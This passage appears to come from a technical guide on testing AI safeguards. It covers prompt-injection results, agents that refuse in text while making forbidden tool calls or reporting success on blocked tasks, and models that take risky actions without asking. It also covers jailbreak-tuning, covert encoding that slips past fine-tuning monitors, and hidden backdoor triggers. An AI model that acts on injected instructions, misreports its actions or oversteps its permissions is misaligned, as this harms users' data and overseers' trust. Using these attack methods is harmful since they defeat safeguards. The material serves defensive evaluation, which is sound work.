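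The order of events makes some of these cases less serious. The researchers scored the model's final message, which came after its calls, so a model may have looked up the data and then declined to share it. The model made one forbidden call in 167 of the 219 cases and two in the other 52. Cartagena and Teixeira count the call itself as the violation, because a real query reaches the database whatever the model writes next. That argument is strong for calls that send or delete something but weaker for lookups, since none of the 219 final replies contained the planted data.

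Other runs are harder to excuse. GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced personal details with "[REDACTED]" in its text but put the real values, such as social security numbers, into a tool call. In one run, Claude identified the prompt in its reasoning as an attempt to manipulate it, but still tried to read four production passwords and keys, assuming the tools' own access controls would stop anything improper. A guard blocked the calls in that run, but other runs had no guard.

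### Why a gap rate of zero does not show safety

A model that never refuses has a gap rate of zero even if it obeys every harmful request, because the rate counts only runs in which the model both refuses and acts. With the tool-encouraging prompt, DeepSeek had the lowest gap rate in the table, 1%, but made a forbidden call in half of its runs. The gap rate can also rise as a model becomes safer. The safety-reinforced prompt raised DeepSeek's gap rate from 4% to 7% while reducing the share of its runs with forbidden calls from 79% to 62%. Testers therefore need the rate of forbidden calls first, and can then use the gap rate to judge how far to trust a refusal.

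A model can also avoid forbidden calls by making no tool calls, as Claude did in 74% of its neutral runs. DeepSeek's surprising improvement with the tool-encouraging prompt had a similar cause, as the share of its runs without any call rose from 7% to 35%. Among neutral runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11–24% of those runs. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead came mainly from not using tools.

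That conclusion may be too harsh. In four of the six workplaces, any call to a tool that held data counted as forbidden, so making no call was often correct. Looking only at runs with a call leaves out most of Claude's correct decisions. Harmless tasks that need the same tools can show whether Claude is judging when a call is appropriate or just avoiding the tools.

### Recognising a danger and acting anyway

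Developers could save effort by asking a model whether an action is safe instead of watching what it does, if its answers matched its actions. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two match. They wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to take an action, such as uploading a file. The situations in each pair differ in only one fact, such as whether company policy permits the upload.

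The researchers tested six models on each situation in three ways. They asked the model for a verdict, allow or block. They asked it at a checkpoint either to take the action or to stop. They also let it continue the task, so it could take the action, do something else or stop. The verdict score is the share of unsafe cases the model would block minus the share of safe cases it would block. The score for the other two tests is the share of safe cases in which the model took the action minus the share of unsafe cases in which it did. A perfect score is 100, and zero means the safety fact made no difference.

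| Model | Verdict | Checkpoint | Continuing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |

When asked for a verdict, GLM would have blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions, but it took 98.3% of them when it continued the task. A model's rank on verdicts also doesn't reliably predict its rank on actions. GLM had the third-highest verdict score but by far the lowest action score.

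The kind of fact also mattered. Four models still responded strongly to an explicit rule when they acted. Qwen, for example, scored 94.5 on such rules in its verdicts and 79.6 in its actions, whereas DeepSeek's score fell from 88.3 to 5.8.

In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues separated the wording of the question from the choice of actions. Presenting the action as a checkpoint decision raised the effect of the safety fact in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. A developer could try this as a safeguard by pausing before each risky call and asking a model to approve it or stop. The experiment recorded only the first response in each situation, and several of the models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how well the pause would work over a long task or with a stronger model.

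Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models behave differently in text and in tool calls because safety training mostly rewards good text and leaves the choice of tools partly untrained. This explanation resembles mismatched generalization and fits both sets of results, but neither study examined the models' internals to check it.

### Injection results by type of agent

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on prompt injection through tool outputs. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared documents large developers had published by May 2026. Anthropic reported injection tests for four types of agent: coding, general tool use, graphical computer use and browsing. OpenAI reported one score for connectors, which link a model to outside services, and didn't show how it changed with repeated attempts. Google published no injection results.

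Anthropic has two main safeguards against injection. Before the model acts on a tool's output, probes flag any text in it that looks like a planted instruction. A separate classifier reads outgoing tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. The table shows results for Fable 5.1, the version before Fable 5.2, which is covered in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The browser test used both safeguards, and the other tests used only probes.

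| Agent | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts: no safeguards | Successful attempts: with safeguards | Scenarios broken: no safeguards | Scenarios broken: with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, standard attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Graphical computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
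| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The two coding rows cover the same model and scenarios and differ only in the attacker. Gray Swan, an AI security company, built both attackers as software that learns from earlier attempts, and it trained the stronger one for longer on more varied attacks. For Claude Opus 5, the stronger attacker raised the success rate from 2.68% to 90.93%. A low rate therefore applies only to the model and attacker tested. Anthropic considers the stronger test harsher than real conditions, because the software was trained on the same 40 scenarios and real attackers rarely know their target so well or can make 200 attempts unnoticed.

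The probes help less against an attacker who can make many attempts. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate on Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but with 200 attempts the attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. The lower rate matters more when an attacker sends one e-mail to thousands of people, because fewer of their agents obey it. The benefit also varies by model. For Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning turned on, the probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate only from 19.47% to 15.76%.

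A separate benchmark includes general tool use and consists of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from public competitions. The chance of a successful attack on Fable 5.1 in a given scenario was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. The fifteen-attempt rate was 4.1% for graphical computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, had an overall rate of 9.2% at fifteen attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 ran without its injection safeguards, while the other companies' models ran as publicly available, with any such safeguards they had.

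Changes to the benchmark make it risky to compare results across system cards. In July, Anthropic reported a 2.0% success rate for Opus 5 after fifteen attempts and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the test conditions had changed, and the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%.

The July results also included no successful browser attacks on Opus 5 with both safeguards on, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal. The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Anthropic's September test used attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so they hadn't been adapted to the safeguards. Even for those attacks, 110 scenarios without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 2.7% on the failure rate in similar scenarios.

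### A fallback that weakened protection

The standard coding attacker succeeded far more often against Fable 5.1 than against Sonnet 5, where its success rate was 0.3%. The cause was another safeguard, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier. When it blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

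The comparison isn't matched, because the classifier chose which requests went to which model, and the 369 may have been easier to resist. The results for Opus 5 provide a second check. In July, when Anthropic tested it without the fallback, the attacker succeeded 0.56% of the time. In September, with the fallback in place, the rate was 2.68%. The rate for Sonnet 5, which never used the fallback, was about 0.3% in both tests.

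The browser results were similar. Fable 5.1's sessions switched to an older model in about 16% of attempts, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of the attempts that switched and about 1% of the rest. But the fallback made no measurable difference in the benchmark drawn from public competitions. The coding attacker had trained on older Claude models, which may explain why it did so well against one.

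A safeguard against one kind of misuse can therefore redirect users to a route with weaker protection against another. A test with the cybersecurity classifier switched off would have missed this gap, because the older model would not have been used.

Anthropic also corrected a settings error that had left reasoning on in some tests labelled "without thinking". The API turned reasoning on whenever the tester left the setting blank. For Opus 5 in graphical computer use, the reported rate without reasoning rose from 0.39% in July to 3.57% in September. The fallback was also new in September, but it probably doesn't explain the rise, because the rate with reasoning fell over the same period. The response record should include the settings the model used as well as those the tester requested.

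### Coding agents and graphical agents

A coding agent reads files and runs commands, while a graphical agent looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. In February 2026, injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 were much more successful in a graphical environment than in a coding one. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's system card that all 200 attempts failed in the coding environment. In the graphical environment, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

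If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have exceeded 78.6% after eight attempts. The attacker needed far more, which suggests that some scenarios were easy to break and others nearly impossible. Anthropic's later graphical tests have 14 scenarios. If this test did too, then 78.6% is 11 scenarios and 57.1% is eight, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

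By September, the order had partly reversed. The standard attacker did much better against Fable 5.1 in coding than in graphical tasks, while the competition attacks still did best in graphical tasks. Developers can't assume that one type of agent is always more vulnerable.

The models' behaviour when making tool calls also differed between settings. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 describes new tests in which both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were easier to misuse in graphical settings. In some cases they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes. Opus 4.6 could also be too eager in both coding and graphical settings, taking risky actions without asking permission. Changing the instructions reduced some of this in coding, but not in graphical tasks. A safeguard written into the system prompt therefore needs to be tested separately on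 each type of agent.

In more recent figures, models don't consistently refuse one kind of task more than the other. In the September card, Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests and 85.7% of malicious computer-use tasks. Opus 5 refused 83.6% and 93.8%. The coding test has 61 malicious prompts, and the computer-use test has 112 different tasks, some of which may use a command line, so the rates don't isolate the effect of working through a screen. A matched test would give an agent the same task twice, once through commands and once through a graphical program.

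### Scoring every call

Halden, the imaginary developer, has an assistant that can read e-mail and files, search the staff database and send messages. Halden's test software records every tool call, including the values the model supplied, what the tool returned and whether a guard blocked the call. The table shows how scoring only the assistant's reply can mislead.

| Tool calls in the log | Reply to the user | Score from the reply alone | Score from the whole run |
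|---|---|---|---|
| Exports the staff database | Refuses to share personal data | Safe | Forbidden call completed |
| Tries to export the database, but a guard blocks it | Reports that the export succeeded | Harmful | Forbidden call attempted and blocked |
| Reads an e-mail, then sends files to an unknown address | Summarises the e-mail accurately | Safe | Injection succeeded |
| None | Refuses to export the database | Safe | Safe |

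The case in the second row is plausible. Cartagena and Teixeira saw some models report success on tasks that a guard had blocked, though they had not yet measured how often this happened.

Tests should count attempted and completed calls separately, because attempts show how the model behaves, while completed calls show how well the whole product limits harm. In *Mind the GAP*, a guard that blocked forbidden calls cut the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6–31 percentage points with the neutral prompt, but the models attempted about as many forbidden calls as before. They had little chance to attempt fewer, because the guard became visible to them only when it rejected a call. Counting only completed calls would make such a model look safe, even though its forbidden calls would go through if it were connected to a tool without the guard.

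Fixed rules work well for calls that are always wrong, such as exporting the whole staff database, but they can miss harm spread over several calls. The rules may permit one call for a list of patients and another for a table of medicines, even though combining the results reveals who has which illness. In these cases, an AI judge or a human reader has to score the whole sequence of calls.

Halden can also extend the harmless test input described earlier to tools by putting one string in a tool's output and a different one in the values of a tool call, then looking for both in the guard's log. If the guard records neither, both paths lack a safeguard, even if it flags test strings in chat.

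### Planting test instructions

To test tool outputs, Halden plants an instruction in the output of each tool and gives the assistant an ordinary task that uses that tool. The instruction is to do something harmless and unrelated to the task, such as calling a dummy tool that only writes to the log. If the dummy call appears in the log, the model obeyed text it should have treated as data.

Outside text can enter in more places than the main body of a page, so Halden also tests attachments, file names, error messages and words visible in a screenshot. Halden has to confirm that the planted text reached the model, which didn't always happen in the 2023 tests of GPT-4. Anthropic selects its browser scenarios so that the model always encounters the attack.

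A model might follow a harmless instruction more readily than a harmful one, so dummy calls may overstate the risk. Halden can follow up with imitation tools that appear to move data or delete files, in an environment isolated from real systems. It repeats each scenario several times and reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. It also runs the same tasks without planted text to check whether the assistant still works and whether the probes wrongly flag ordinary documents.

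These tests can also show when a safeguard is running but stops few attacks. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 13.8% of the time with no safeguards, 10.8% with the original safeguards and 1.9% with improved ones.

### Marking untrusted text and limiting permissions

A model receives the user's request and a web page's text as one sequence, so it can more easily mistake one for the other. The software that runs the agent can mark everything a tool returns with its source and a note that it is data to read, not instructions to follow. The software should also remove any copies of those marks from incoming text, or an attacker could forge them. The marks need to stay with the text when the model summarises a page or passes it to another agent. Halden can measure the marks' effect by sending the same planted instruction with and without them.

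Marks and probes will still miss some attacks. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. The agent's permissions should therefore limit what a missed attack can do. Anthropic considers agents most exposed when they can both read private data and act on a user's behalf. Halden can separate these abilities by letting the assistant that reads outside e-mail write drafts but not send them.

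Suppose the assistant reads a million outside messages a day, one in 10,000 contains an injection, and 1% of those succeed, which makes one success a day. Each success could expose a customer's mailbox if the assistant can send files to any address, but if it can only save drafts, the customer finds a strange draft and can delete it. Requiring approval for sending has a similar effect, but people who approve dozens of routine actions may stop reading the requests. Halden could ask for approval only for unusual actions, such as writing to a new address, and set fixed limits on the rest.

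The service behind the tool has to enforce these limits, because a model can supply any values in a call, as a GPT-4 food delivery assistant did in 2023. An engineer can test the limits by signing in with the assistant's credentials and sending a forbidden call directly to the service. If the service accepts the call, only the model's judgement protects the data.

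## Testing fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning services let customers train a copy of a developer's model on their own examples. A customer uploads requests paired with the answers it wants, the provider trains the copy, and the customer calls it through the API. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* gives a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

On the paths covered so far, the model keeps its refusal training, even where that training works badly. Fine-tuning changes the weights that refusal training shaped, so a safety test of the original model no longer applies to the tuned one. In January 2024 Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI policy, called customer fine-tuning "fundamentally at odds" with the original model's guardrails. If a classifier also guards the model, fine-tuning leaves that classifier unchanged.

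One training job can produce several models. OpenAI saves a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the data and keeps the last three. Its customers can also start a new job from a model they have already tuned. Microsoft lets customers copy tuned models to other regions and subscriptions and train them further there. Safety results for one of these models may not hold for the others.

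### Where a provider can act

Before training starts, the provider can run a classifier on the customer's examples. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm that stops the job if it finds anything above a set severity. Such a check can find openly harmful text, but it doesn't show how training on harmless text will change the model. In the 2023 API study, fine-tuning on some harmless datasets removed GPT-4's safeguards.

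Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail this check, so someone can keep submitting altered versions for free. In response, a provider can count each account's rejected jobs. Microsoft keeps only the final verdict on each tuned model and doesn't store training data for these evaluations, which protects customers' privacy but leaves less evidence for a later investigation.

During training, the provider can limit the number of passes through the data and the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. It can also mix in harmless examples of its own. These measures don't require the provider to guess a customer's intentions, but they also restrict what honest customers can teach the model. Google Cloud lets customers choose the number of passes, the learning rate and the size of the adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the model, according to *Tune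 Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

After training, the provider can test the model before the customer can use it. OpenAI tests 13 categories of harm and blocks the model if too many answers fail in any of them. Microsoft simulates conversations covering the same four categories as its data check. These tests can reveal damage from data that looked harmless, but only on the requests the provider chose. OpenAI's categories include advice on illegal acts, but neither company's list names biological weapons or hacking, so passing may be weak evidence of safety in either area. Both companies tell customers which categories failed, which helps honest customers fix their data but also helps attackers adjust theirs.

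Once the model is in use, guards can check the requests it receives and the answers it gives. Microsoft applies filters to both by default on its text models, though customers can change the filter settings for each deployment. These checks cover the customer's actual use of the model, but they can miss harm that isn't recognisable in any single exchange.

### Jailbreak-tuning

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether commercial fine-tuning services could stop a customer from removing a model's safeguards. The research, from the non-profit FAR.AI, covered five OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1, three Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI and Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI and Bedrock screened training data, but Vertex AI did not.

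The attack adds a jailbreak to harmful training examples and mixes them with ordinary ones, so the model learns to comply with harmful requests that contain the jailbreak. Most experiments used 100 harmful examples, or 2% of the data. The researchers scored each tuned model on 60 harmful requests with StrongREJECT, a test in which GPT-4o mini judges whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. Scores run from 0 for a useless answer to 1 for a fully useful one.

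The most effective jailbreaks relied on competing objectives, the conflict between helping and refusing described earlier. Fine-tuning with these jailbreaks produced scores of about 0.8 or more on every main model. Without tuning, several strong jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. Tuning jobs on the commercial services cost about $50 on average. The attack on GPT-4.1 took ten minutes of engineering work and less than an hour in total.

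Fine-tuning on the harmful examples without a jailbreak did less damage. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after this training, but at least 0.7 when the examples also included an innocent instruction about style. Bedrock's screening blocked harmful data for fine-tuning Claude when the data contained no jailbreak, but accepted versions with one. A provider that tested its screening only with plainly harmful data would therefore have overestimated how well it worked.

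StrongREJECT measures whether an answer is direct and detailed, not whether it is correct. The results therefore show that the models became willing to help, but not how much dangerous help they could give. Three of the four OpenAI models tested on general knowledge did about as well after the attack as before, which is indirect evidence that the models kept their abilities. The harmful examples came mainly from one dataset of questions and answers, so agents might respond differently.

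In further experiments on two open models with eight billion parameters, as few as ten harmful examples among 5,000 could remove refusal almost entirely under some training settings. This is a serious problem for data screening, because a classifier that wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless examples would flag about ten in a harmless dataset of that size, the same number as in the attack. More passes through the data and higher learning rates increased the damage, so limiting them would help. At the lowest settings, however, the models would probably learn little from honest customers' data either.

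Murphy and colleagues note that researchers have proposed many ways to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, but none has proved robust. They advise companies that release any tunable model to assume they are also releasing a version without safeguards. Before offering fine-tuning, a company would therefore have to show that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed.

### When every example looks harmless

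In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, argue that what they call pointwise checks can't be enough, even if better classifiers might catch more harmful training examples. Pointwise checks judge each training example or exchange by itself and keep no record of the others.

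The argument assumes that providers allow some harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to translate or classify it. It also assumes that a model can answer such a request in several ordinary ways, and that the same variations appear across many requests. If both assumptions are true, a customer can give the variations a secret meaning. Each request is then permitted and each answer looks normal, so a pointwise check doesn't detect the harmful information, which is encoded in the model's choice of variation.

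The attack trains a model to signal its answers to harmful multiple-choice questions through harmless differences in what it writes. Davies and colleagues tested two versions on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which accepted the training data. They asked the tuned models 61 new questions about explosive devices and 39 about copyright theft. They built two monitors with OpenAI's o1-mini, one to look for policy violations and the other for suspicious exchanges. For comparison, they ran two older attacks that hide harmful text in a code. The table shows the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly without being blocked. Guessing would score about 25%.

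| Attack | Explosives, no monitors | Explosives, both monitors | Copyright, no monitors | Copyright, both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variations, version A | 98.4% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless variations, version B | 98.4% | 82.0% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Older attack, letter cipher | 62.3% | 16.4% | 100% | 28.2% |
| Older attack, text hidden in verse | 90.2% | 34.4% | 94.9% | 23.1% |

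The monitors stopped most of the coded exchanges because they looked odd, and a stronger monitor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could decode many of the hidden requests. That ability doesn't help against harmless variations, because a single exchange contains nothing to decode. The few blocks in the first two rows were mostly mistakes, in which a monitor blocked a request that the rules allowed because it contained harmful text.

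The experiment is narrower than the argument. An answer to a question with four options carries at most two bits of information, and the attacker needed questions with known answers for training. Davies and colleagues suggest that a model could spell out longer answers one letter at a time, but they didn't test this. A 1,000-letter answer would take 1,000 requests, which might attract attention. The researchers don't consider their method the most practical attack on a fine-tuning service.

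A provider could also try to make one of the premises false. Refusing every request that contains harmful text would stop the attack, but it would also prevent translators and content moderators from using the service. The provider could give all routine answers the same wording, but an attacker might use another difference between answers, such as length. The argument does not establish whether a provider could detect the attack by looking at many exchanges together.

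### Checks that look beyond one example

In the main experiment, every training example contained a question about explosives or copyright theft. Each example was permissible, but a dataset made up entirely of such questions is unusual, and a simple count would have revealed that. Davies and colleagues also tried training data with no harmful text, where a count of harmful topics would have found nothing. After this training, GPT-4o still answered 69–97% of the harmful questions correctly with both monitors running, depending on the version and the subject.

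The researchers' questions to the tuned model still contained harmful text, so a provider could count such requests for each account. Suppose one in 1,000 requests from ordinary customers contains text about explosives. An ordinary customer who had sent 500 requests would probably have sent at most one of these, while an attacker might have sent hundreds. A more advanced detector could look for links between the options in a question and small differences in the replies. Davies and colleagues made these links harder to find by teaching GPT-4o mini up to nine phrasings for each answer, with little loss of accuracy. They didn't build a detector that examines many samples, so their results don't show how well one would work.

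Counting violations by account does not show which user is responsible when many people share the account. On 11 November 2026, Google introduced a label that lets resellers attach an anonymous identifier for each user, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. If the reseller adds the labels correctly, Google can link violations to one person instead of a whole project.

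Identity checks can help providers avoid false alarms. A content moderation company might send harmful text in every request, just as an attacker would, but a provider that knows its customer can more easily tell the two apart. Checks may also deter people who don't want their names attached to an attack. They are less effective against a stolen account or a dishonest employee of an approved customer, as the misuse of Anthropic's contractor key showed.

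A narrower service gives the customer less control over what the model learns. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a method in which the customer supplies requests and a grader, a program or model that scores answers. The model writes several answers to each request, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The customer can't insert harmful answers, but a grader could reward the model when it complies with a harmful request. The provider therefore has to review the grader as well as the requests. Neither of the two 2025 studies tested this kind of service.

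Output guards are probably the best available defence against jailbreak-tuning, because most of the resulting answers are in plain language. But the guard must then also make up for the refusals the model has lost. Suppose a model originally gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests and its guard misses 5% of those answers. Users then receive harmful answers to 0.1% of harmful requests. If tuning raises the model's rate to 90%, that share rises to 4.5% with the same guard. A guard that reads one exchange at a time also has little to detect in answers that signal through harmless variations.

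### Services available in late 2026

The large providers still offer fine-tuning, but mostly for older or smaller models. OpenAI is closing its service, as described earlier. On 14 January 2027, about a week after new training jobs end, it will also shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of the three models its guide lists for tuning. In the part of an e-mail quoted by the software company Tessl, OpenAI explained that newer models follow instructions better and that prompting has become cheaper, but did not mention safety.

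Microsoft still lets existing customers fine-tune some of the same models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It says it also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to customers in general and of GPT-5 by invitation only. The invitation rule limits who can tune GPT-5, whether or not Microsoft adopted it for safety.

Google has expanded fine-tuning for its newer models. It made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, shortly after releasing the first Gemini 4 models. This autumn Google Cloud also added a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning to its web console, where customers can write their own graders in Python.

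Most of the models Amazon lets customers fine-tune are from its own Nova family, but the list also includes Claude 3 Haiku. In February 2026, AWS announced that Bedrock customers could also use reinforcement fine-tuning on OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen models. Anyone can download these open models and train them elsewhere, so strict screening on Bedrock would do little to stop a determined attacker from removing their safeguards.

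| Service | Tunable models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, for existing customers | Training-data screening in 2025; test of 13 harm categories |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, o4-mini, and GPT-5 by invitation | Data check and model test in four harm categories, documented for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini; default filters on text models |
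| Google Cloud | Gemini models, including 3.8 Flash | No training-data screening in 2025, according to Murphy and colleagues |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-OSS and Qwen | Training-data screening in 2025, according to Murphy and colleagues |

The 2025 entries may be out of date, since companies can change their screening without announcing it. Gemini 3.8 Flash is much newer than any model in the two studies, so its resistance to these attacks needs to be tested separately.

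### A release test for a tuned model

Microsoft (2025) advises customers to rerun their evaluations, including red-team tests, after reinforcement fine-tuning. A provider can do the same before it releases any tuned model. Suppose a customer of Halden, the imaginary developer, has tuned H3 on 5,000 customer service conversations. Halden takes the 300 harmful and 100 harmless requests from H3's safety test and sends each one to both H3 and the tuned version on the same day.

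Suppose H3 gives harmful answers to 6 of the 300 harmful requests and the tuned model to 27. Four requests succeed on both models, 23 only on the tuned one and two only on H3. McNemar's test, described earlier, gives (23 − 2)² / 25 = 17.6. If the customer's training had no effect on refusal, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 100,000, so the training has almost certainly weakened refusal. The 100 harmless requests show whether the tuned model still answers ordinary questions.

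To find out whether the customer's data is the cause, Halden can fine-tune another copy of H3 on 5,000 ordinary examples with the same settings. If that copy also gives about 27 harmful answers, the service is weakening the safeguards, and Halden needs to change how it trains models. If it gives close to six, Halden should examine the customer's data more closely.

Halden then repeats the test with the customer's system prompt and output format, since the tuned model will probably run with both. It also adds known jailbreaks. One GPT-4 model tuned in 2023 had seemed fairly safe until researchers supplied the opening words of an answer. Murphy and colleagues found that jailbreaks that worked better as prompts alone also tended to do more damage when used in tuning. Halden can therefore use prompt tests, which need no tuning, to choose which jailbreaks to include, although the study had few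 data points for this link.

Halden needs to separately test each checkpoint that the customer can use, and test again after any further training. A copy in another region has the same weights, so Halden doesn't need to repeat all 400 requests there. But it still needs to send a harmless test input, because the new deployment may not call the guard.

### Why a pass doesn't rule out hidden triggers

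A customer can train a model so that it behaves harmfully only when a request contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. This model could refuse all 300 harmful requests in Halden's test because none of them contains the phrase, and sending 3,000 requests without it wouldn't help. Guessing the phrase is also impractical, because there are 10<sup>16</sup> possible four-word sequences from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

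Murphy and colleagues trained models with triggers made of random words and found that, on several models, the triggers made the harmful training more effective and harder to notice. The effect was inconsistent in the smaller open models. In their main comparison, they tested these models only with the triggers present, so the results don't show how safe they would have looked in an ordinary release test.

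The provider has one advantage because the customer had to include the trigger in the training data. Halden can add system prompts, style instructions and stray phrases from randomly chosen training examples to its harmful test requests. If 2% of the examples contain the trigger, 300 such requests have a 99.8% chance of including it at least once. If only 0.2% contain it, the chance falls to 45%, and Halden would need about 1,500 requests to reach 95%. These figures assume that Halden copies the whole trigger and that it still works in a new request.

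Halden has to read every harmful answer from this test instead of relying on the overall failure rate. A trigger in 2% of the training examples would appear in only about six of the 300 requests, so a model that answered harmfully every time it appeared might still have a failure rate of 2%. The method also wouldn't expose the attack by Davies and colleagues, since the answers would look harmless even with the trigger present.

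An attacker eventually has to use the trigger, which gives the output guard and offline monitoring another chance to catch the attack. If a tuned model that passed its release test starts producing clusters of harmful answers, Halden can search the requests that led to them for a shared phrase. It can then look for that phrase in the customer's training data, if it kept the data, and suspend the model and its checkpoints and copies.

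## Deciding what to fix and when coverage is enough

Once a developer has confirmed a coverage gap, it has to choose a remedy and decide how much risk it can leave in place. Remedies can slow a product down, block honest users or expose their data, so closing every gap in the strictest way would make the product much worse for them.

### Five remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Delay | False alarms | Privacy | Lost use |
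|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the safeguard to the path | Hours for a routing change, longer for new training data | New ones on this path | The guard reads traffic it didn't read before | Little beyond the false alarms |
| Move it to a point all traffic must pass | A large engineering project, then a short wait on each request | On every path | The guard reads everyone's traffic | Every product may stop if the guard fails |
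| Restrict or close the path | Almost none | None | None | Honest users lose the path too |
| Limit the path to vetted users | Time to check each applicant | Fewer for approved users | Applicants reveal who they are and what they do | People who don't qualify lose access |
| Accept the risk and monitor it | None for users, but staff find harm only afterwards | They take up reviewers' time | The developer keeps logs | None |

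Even when extending a safeguard requires retraining, the work can be quick. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test in which the company had a model write variations on known jailbreaks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of later attacks from the same red-teaming data fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it an hour or two, though deployment could add days. The false positive rate on one set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

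Moving the guard to a shared point can also protect paths nobody has listed. This fixes missing safeguards better than it fixes weak transfer, because a text guard at the gateway still can't evaluate tone of voice.

Closing a path makes sense when few people need it. Halden, the imaginary developer, could switch off the fallback to its older H2 model, and customers would then get an error when H3 was overloaded. Accepting the risk is reasonable for a minor gap if someone reads the logs and sets a date to review the decision.

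### One model with two levels of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model weights as two products. Fable 5 went on general release with broader classifier coverage than earlier models. When a user asks it about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the fallback described earlier sends the request to a weaker model, and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

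Fallbacks to a less capable model occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected some users much more than others. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which removed most of the model's value for biologists, though users in fields such as accounting might not have noticed. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. By August, a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model.

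Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool. Part of that drop came from a decision to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, so the figure reflects a looser rule as well as a more accurate safeguard.

Users and testers need to know when a switch to the weaker model happens, because that model can be easier to hijack, as the prompt injection tests showed. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's help with building advanced AI without telling users, then began notifying them after an angry response.

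Monitoring reduced customers' privacy. The 30-day data retention mentioned earlier applied to all traffic to the two models, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, while Anthropic's software scans them and sends any warnings to the customer's staff.

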